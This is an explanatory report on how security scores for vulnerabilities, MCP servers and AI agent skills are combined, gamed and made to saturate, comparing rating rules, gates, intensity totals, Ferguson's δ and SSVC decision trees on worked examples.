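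According to Bitsight's *Guest Network and Honeypot Exclusion Overview*, a company can exclude its guest Wi-Fi from its rating for a year at a time if a senior manager signs a form. Findings from the guest network stay visible on Bitsight's platform but no longer affect the rating. Bitsight checks that the network has had no open ports for three months, has shown no sign of hosting websites for three weeks, and has at most 256 addresses per block. Companies can also exclude honeypots (decoys meant to attract attackers), and findings from these disappear from the platform.

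Bitsight is stricter about test networks. Its *Testing related Networks* says that an outside observer can't determine what some traffic is for, so Bitsight keeps the addresses involved in the rating and lets their owner add only an explanation.

These policies show where gaming could occur but not how common it is. Finance Derivative's *Security Ratings 101* alleges that some raters let customers remove subsidiaries that lower their ratings, but it doesn't name those raters and promotes a stricter approach of its own. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, partly because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* discourage raters from publicising individual ratings.

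### What happens at thresholds

Evidence from credit ratings is stronger because researchers can see how companies' finances change near a published limit. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) examines more than 20,000 reports by the rating agency S&P. Many state a debt-to-earnings ratio at which S&P might downgrade the company. The distribution of companies' actual ratios jumps at these limits, but not at artificial limits the researchers calculated from industry averages.

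Much of the response was real improvement. Companies with tighter limits borrowed less, kept more equity and increased their profit margins. A threshold can therefore have the effect its designers intended, and a cluster of scores just inside a band doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

But a real change can also do harm elsewhere. Begley found in *Real costs of corporate credit ratings* (2015) that companies near a threshold cut useful spending before issuing bonds. According to CPA Practice Advisor, they were 40% more likely to reduce research and development, and their innovation and profits later declined. A developer makes the same kind of trade by postponing a major redesign to clear minor findings before a scan.

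Rewarding perfect scores can make scores saturate even if the formula doesn't. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) shows, in a theoretical model of online shops, that a large bonus for the top rating draws almost every seller to that rating. Suppose 100 sellers have these honest ratings, and 80% of those below five stars then pay to reach five.

| Rating | Sellers before | Share that are good | Sellers after | Share that are good |
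|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 10 | 90% | 82 | 55% |
| 4.9 | 30 | 70% | 6 | 70% |
| Lower | 60 | 40% | 12 | 40% |

A seller with 4.9 stars is now more likely to be good than one with 5.0, but this rarely helps buyers because only six such sellers remain. Knowing about the manipulation doesn't help them find the good sellers among the 82. Nguyen assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating find manipulation equally easy and that no seller improves. If safe developers could reach the top more easily than unsafe ones, a perfect score would remain more informative.

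### Secret formulas, published formulas and audits

A secret scoring formula makes it harder to land exactly on a threshold. *Credit and Voting* (2024) found no clustering at lenders' limits in American consumers' credit scores, which are calculated with a proprietary formula. By contrast, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that mortgage applicants cluster just below known limits, such as debt payments of 50% of income. Secrecy may not be the main reason for the difference, because borrowers can choose the size of a loan more precisely than they can control a credit score.

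Keeping a formula secret also doesn't hide which facts affect the score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) notes that FICO's credit scores use a proprietary formula but depend on things people can manipulate, such as the number of open bank accounts. A scanner that developers can run as often as they like reveals even more. If it adds fixed points for each of four severity levels, a developer can work out all four values by removing one finding at each level in turn and watching the score change.

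Buyers can't check a secret formula for mistakes. The *MCP-in-SoS* formula is public, so anyone can discover that adding flaws sometimes improves the score. Publishing a combining rule is therefore usually better than keeping it secret. The publisher can still make it hard to predict when a scan will happen or which servers will be inspected more closely.

A better formula can stop harmless tools from diluting a score, but it can't show whether a claimed safeguard exists or whether the scan covered all the code. Only an audit can do that, and auditing a random sample may be enough to deter false claims. Suppose a false claim is worth $1,000 to a developer and the publisher audits one score in ten at random. If an audit always exposes the claim and cancels the benefit, a penalty above $9,000 makes lying unprofitable on average.

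Audits depend on the auditor's independence, though. Companies pay S&P to rate them, and Huang and colleagues found that S&P set looser limits where this conflict of interest was stronger. A marketplace that earns money from popular servers would have a similar conflict if it audited them itself.

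## A better procedure, worked through on the example systems

No formula in the earlier sections could give severe flaws enough weight, distinguish large systems from one another and also resist gaming. The following procedure therefore uses gates for the conditions that nothing may offset, an uncapped total to measure the remaining risk, and a bounded number only for display.

1. Group the findings that have one root cause.
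2. Check the gates.
3. Give each group a probability and convert it to an intensity.
4. Add the intensities for each kind of harm, then for the whole system.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs to get a range.
6. Publish the gates, harms and range together.

Every input in the example is an assumption. The probabilities are still 40%, 15%, 5% and 1% for critical, high, medium and low findings.

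### Grouping by root cause

Findings about AI agents often overlap. OWASP deliberately repeats some material across its ten core risks because many real examples share causes. As under the CVE rules, two findings belong together if developers can't fix them independently.

Suppose five of server B's eight medium flaws come from one outdated library. Those five become one group, and B then has four groups. The next table gives the assumed result for each server.

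| | Findings | Groups | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Server C | 36 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Server D | 180 | 66 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each group gets the probability of its most severe finding, so B's library counts as 5%. Five independent flaws at 5% each would have a combined probability of 23%, and the true probability may lie between these two figures. The range in step 5 allows for this.

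### Gates

Because a weighted average lets strengths offset a critical weakness, Lonkar concludes that a score may be used to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but not to decide whether they meet them.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a similar order of steps for releasing agents. It combines several dimensions of readiness in a geometric mean, then applies blocking rules that can stop a release no matter how high the mean is.

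The example uses two gates:

- The system has no confirmed critical flaw.
- No agent combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, unless a person approves each outgoing message.

Servers A, C and D fail the first gate and agent E fails the second. Only server B passes. Critical flaws still count in the total, so D's developer can see progress after each repair, even though D fails the gate until the last critical flaw is fixed.

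### Adding intensities for each harm

The intensities of critical, high, medium and low groups are 0.511, 0.163, 0.051 and 0.010. Suppose critical flaws allow both data theft and outages, high and low ones allow only theft, and medium ones allow only outages. For server C:

- Theft: 2 × 0.511 + 3 × 0.163 + 10 × 0.010 = 1.61
- Outage: 2 × 0.511 + 5 × 0.051 = 1.28
- Total, with each group counted once: 1.87

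The two harms add up to more than the total because both include the critical flaws.

Agent E's attack graph gave an 8% chance of theft, which is an intensity of 0.08.

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) deals with the union's saturation by averaging the risks of an agent's skills, weighted by how often it uses each one. The result is a risk per use, which harmless activity can dilute. An agent that uses a single skill with a 40% risk ten times scores 40%. If it also uses a harmless skill 90 times, its score falls to 4%, although it uses the risky skill as often as before. Adding intensities avoids this dilution.

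### A range for the inputs and for dependence

If the true intensity for each severity could be as low as half or as high as twice the assumed one, the range runs from half the grouped total to twice the total before grouping. For server C, that is from about 0.9 (half of 1.87) to about 4.8 (twice 2.39).

Server D's range starts at 3.0, so it overlaps with C's. The order of the two is still certain as long as a given severity means the same on both servers, because D has more groups at every severity than C has ungrouped findings.

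The order of A and B is uncertain. If critical flaws are half as dangerous as assumed and medium ones twice as dangerous, A falls to 0.26 and B rises to 0.41.

Dependence matters more when someone converts the total into the chance of at least one break-in. For server C, this chance is 85% if the groups are independent, but it could be as low as 40% if the same circumstances decide every attack. The publisher should therefore print the assumption next to the percentage.

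### The results beside the older rules

The operators of a server directory may still want a number from 0 to 100. One option is 100 × t / (1 + t), where t is the total intensity. This index flattens much more slowly than the union. The union rounds to 100 at an intensity of about 5.3, while the index rounds to 100 at 199. The index is not a probability, and no later calculation should use it.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D | Agent E |
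|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average finding | 40 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | – |
| Worst finding | 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Union | 40% | 34% | 91% | 99.999% | 0% |
| Intensity before grouping | 0.51 | 0.41 | 2.39 | 11.93 | 0 |
| **Procedure:** gates | Fail (critical flaw) | Pass | Fail (critical flaws) | Fail (critical flaws) | Fail (tool combination) |
| Theft | 0.51 | 0 | 1.61 | 4.99 | 0.08 |
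| Outage | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.28 | 4.09 | 0 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.87 | 6.02 | 0.08 |
| Range of the total | 0.3–1.0 | 0.1–0.8 | 0.9–4.8 | 3.0–23.9 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Display index | 34 | 17 | 65 | 86 | 8 |

A public entry for server C could read: "Blocked: two critical flaws. Theft 1.6, outage 1.3, total 1.9 (0.9 to 4.8)." *SkillVetBench* similarly recommends ranking skills by the exact value of its own score and using the band only for the gate.

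### Measuring discrimination

The simplest measure is the share of system pairs that a score separates. The five examples form ten pairs. The worst finding separates seven, the capped sum eight, the average nine (counting E's missing average as 0), and the union and the intensity all ten. The average does well on this measure even though it ranks server A far above server D, so a score can separate systems without ordering them correctly.

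A stricter count includes only the pairs whose order holds throughout the range. By this count, the procedure separates eight of the ten pairs, but it can't determine the order of A and B or of B and E.

For scores with bands, Ferguson's δ measures how evenly the systems are spread. Hankins (2007), in *Questionnaire discrimination*, extended it to questionnaires with several answers per question. With n systems, k bands and f systems in a given band, it is

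δ = (n² − Σf²) / (n² − n²/k).

δ is 0 if every system is in the same band and 1 if all bands hold equal numbers. CVSS splits OWASP's ten worked examples 3, 3, 3 and 1 across its four bands, which gives a δ of 0.96. AIVSS puts seven of them in Critical and three in High, which gives 0.56.

Hankins calculated δ for two ways of scoring a health questionnaire that 14,761 people had answered. The two methods were equally reliable, but δ was 0.96 for the first and 0.73 for the second. The second method gave more than half the people the lowest possible score.

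Terluin, Knol and colleagues argue in *Understanding Ferguson's δ* (2009) that the measure should be abandoned because it counts differences that come from measurement error and depends heavily on who takes the test. The same depression scale had a δ of 0.30 among employees, most of whom had no symptoms, and 0.98 among patients with depressive symptoms. For the same reason, one scanner's δ on careful developers' servers can't be compared with another's on a random sample. This is less of a problem when two combining rules score the same servers from the same findings, but a higher δ could still come from noise.

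A team with a fixed repair budget can count how many places on its list the score determines. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data for early 2026, CVSS scores determined only 169 of 758 places, because 1,434 vulnerabilities tied for the other 589. The tie-breaking rule excluded every tied vulnerability published after 11 February. Martinuz and Ceravolo recommend reporting this rule with the results.

Ranks should also stay roughly the same under reasonable changes to the weights. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) tests ratings of positioning, navigation and timing systems by drawing weights at random, including extreme sets that put almost all the weight on one category. It compares each resulting ranking with the equal-weight ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It also reports the highest and lowest rank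 each system reaches.

In the example, swapping A and B reverses one of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Across the whole range, D ranks first and C second, while A ranks third or fourth, B third to fifth, and E fourth or fifth. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern among countries, where changes to the weights or the formula mattered most in the middle of the ranking.

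Changing the weights slightly is a weak test of a composite score. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites Saltelli's warning that untested composite scores can be "constructed to tell any story". It varies its two largest weights by five percentage points, and the new rankings correlate with the original at more than 0.99. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean has a larger effect, moving Italy from 24th place to 29th. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes a more thorough test that varies the weights, the formula and the treatment of missing data, and can also leave out individual measures.

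### Replacing the score with a decision tree

Security teams can also do without a score. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree to choose an action for each vulnerability. The version that CISA (2022) published for US governments and critical infrastructure has four decision points.

| Decision point | Question | Answers |
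|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Are attackers using the vulnerability? | No evidence, public proof of concept, active use |
| Automatable | Can attackers reliably automate the attack? | No, yes |
| Technical impact | How much control does the attacker gain? | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being | How much do essential functions and people's welfare depend on the system? | Low, medium, high |

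Each combination of answers leads to one of four outcomes. Track means fixing the vulnerability on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. Act means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. Of the 36 combinations, 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act.

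Suppose server A's flaw lets an attacker run any command, and someone has published a working example. The attack can be automated and gives total control. The outcome is Track if the server's importance is low, Track* if it is medium and Attend if it is high. Once attackers start using the flaw, the outcomes become Attend, Act and Act, in the same order.

The tree does no arithmetic on ordinal labels, and it produces an action that a manager can understand. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* offers separate trees for suppliers, for organisations that install software and for coordinators, because the same flaw can require different responses from each. It also encourages these groups to define their own decision points.

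SSVC can be very coarse, however. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, applied it to 659 vulnerability records from a reconstruction of the power network that attackers shut down in Ukraine in 2015. The outcome was Track for 621 of them, Track* for 9, Attend for 27 and Act for 2. This distribution has a δ of only 0.15. (Three of the six researchers work for Lockheed Martin, whose own scoring system was part of the comparison.)

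A low δ may be acceptable here, because a team can work through 29 urgent records and most vulnerabilities may be able to wait. But if the team has time for 100, the tree doesn't show which of the 621 records in Track to handle first.

The answer about mission and well-being can also dominate the result. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* applied CISA's tree to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities three times, once for each answer. When the answer was medium, the three most urgent categories held 8, 13 and 37 vulnerabilities. When it was high, they together held more than half of the 600, because 11 of the 12 combinations with a high answer in CISA's table lead to something more urgent than Track. An organisation that calls all its systems essential therefore makes the results saturate again.

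The tree also has no option for "unknown", which the publisher of a skill directory would often need. CISA tells assessors to choose the most reasonable assumption instead.

Neither study shows that organisations following SSVC suffer fewer break-ins. Checking SSVC's outcomes against a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities would be circular, because both studies used such a catalogue to answer the first question.

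SSVC also rates vulnerabilities one at a time. If a team labels each server by its most urgent outcome, C and D can easily get the same label. Counting the outcomes would separate them. Agent E has no vulnerability to put into CISA's tree, though an organisation could write a tree whose first question is which tools an agent combines.

Turning the outcomes back into numbers loses much of the benefit. Hellsten and colleagues suggest multiplying the CVSS score by 0.2 for Track, 0.5 for Track*, 0.8 for Attend or 1 for Act, and then by 1 plus the EPSS score. If two findings both have an EPSS score of 3%, one with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a Track outcome gets 2.0, and one with a CVSS score of 4.0 and an Attend outcome gets 3.3. If the multiplier for Track were 0.4, the first finding would get 4.0 and rank above the second. Hellsten and colleagues call the formula a heuristic and leave testing it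 to later work.

### Ordered comparisons and ordered weighted averages

Two other methods need less judgement than a full set of probabilities but preserve more detail than a tree.

An ordered comparison ranks systems by their number of critical findings and breaks ties by the number of high findings, then medium, then low. It ranks the examples D, C, A, B and E, the same order as the procedure, without using points or probabilities. It is also less sensitive than the points system to disagreement about one label. If an assessor lowers A's flaw from critical to high, A still ranks above B, which it does not under the points system.

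*SkillDRE* uses this order to choose between versions of a skill. It checked 1,703 pairs of versions for cases where narrower gaps between the points would let milder findings outweigh a severe one. It calls the strict priority a design choice, not a measure of relative harm. The priority can be wrong because one critical flaw outranks any number of high-severity ones. With the example probabilities, 100 independent high-severity flaws have an intensity of 16.3, about 32 times that of one critical flaw.

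An ordered weighted average sorts the findings from worst to mildest and gives each position a weight. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) shows that equal weights give the ordinary average and that putting all the weight on the first position gives the maximum. Weights that fall from the worst finding to the mildest suit cautious users, as *An extension of Ordered Weighted Averaging over intervals* (2024) explains.

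Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and positions without a finding count as 0. Server A gets 40 × 1/2 = 20, B gets 5.0, C gets 33.6 and D gets 40.0. The rule separates C from D, which the maximum cannot do. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016) first tried a plain maximum, then likewise used ordered weights to reduce ties between attacks. But the weights add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed that of the worst finding. Rounded to one decimal place, D is already at this limit, so a server with twice as many critical flaws would also get 40.0.

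### Where the procedure still fails

The numbers are still judgements. If critical flaws had a probability of 20% instead of 40%, server A's intensity would be 0.22, almost the same as B's 0.21. The total also counts a theft and an outage as equally bad, and only the buyer knows how much harm each would do.

Grouping has a large effect too. It lowers D's total from 11.93 to 6.02, as much as fixing between 11 and 12 critical flaws would. The publisher should therefore also show the total before grouping.

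Data on rare harms is scarce. Lonkar's formula requires about 2,995 independent cases without a single occurrence to show, with 95% confidence, that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A publisher that followed 300 servers would need ten years without an incident, and the servers would change long before then. The probability of such a rare harm will usually come from experts or from models of similar attacks.

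Gates can also be too wide. In the example, agent E fails with an 8% chance of theft, while server B passes with a 19% chance of an outage. This may be the right decision if theft is much worse than an outage, or if nobody trusts the 8% estimate. Otherwise, the buyer should either let E run under tighter limits or set a maximum total that B must also meet.

False alarms also add up across gates, as they do across skills. A person can check the alarms, but this takes time. Lonkar's rule is that a check is worthwhile when the chance that the automatic decision is right falls below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the reviewer's error rate, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of a wrong decision.

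Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, a review costs $50 and wrongly blocking a system costs $1,000. Automatic blocking is then better than review only if more than 1 − 0.10 − 50/1,000 = 85% of alarms are real. Only about 18% of the forbidden skill combinations that Wang, Qian and colleagues' checker flagged were real risks, so a gate built on that checker should send its alarms to a reviewer.
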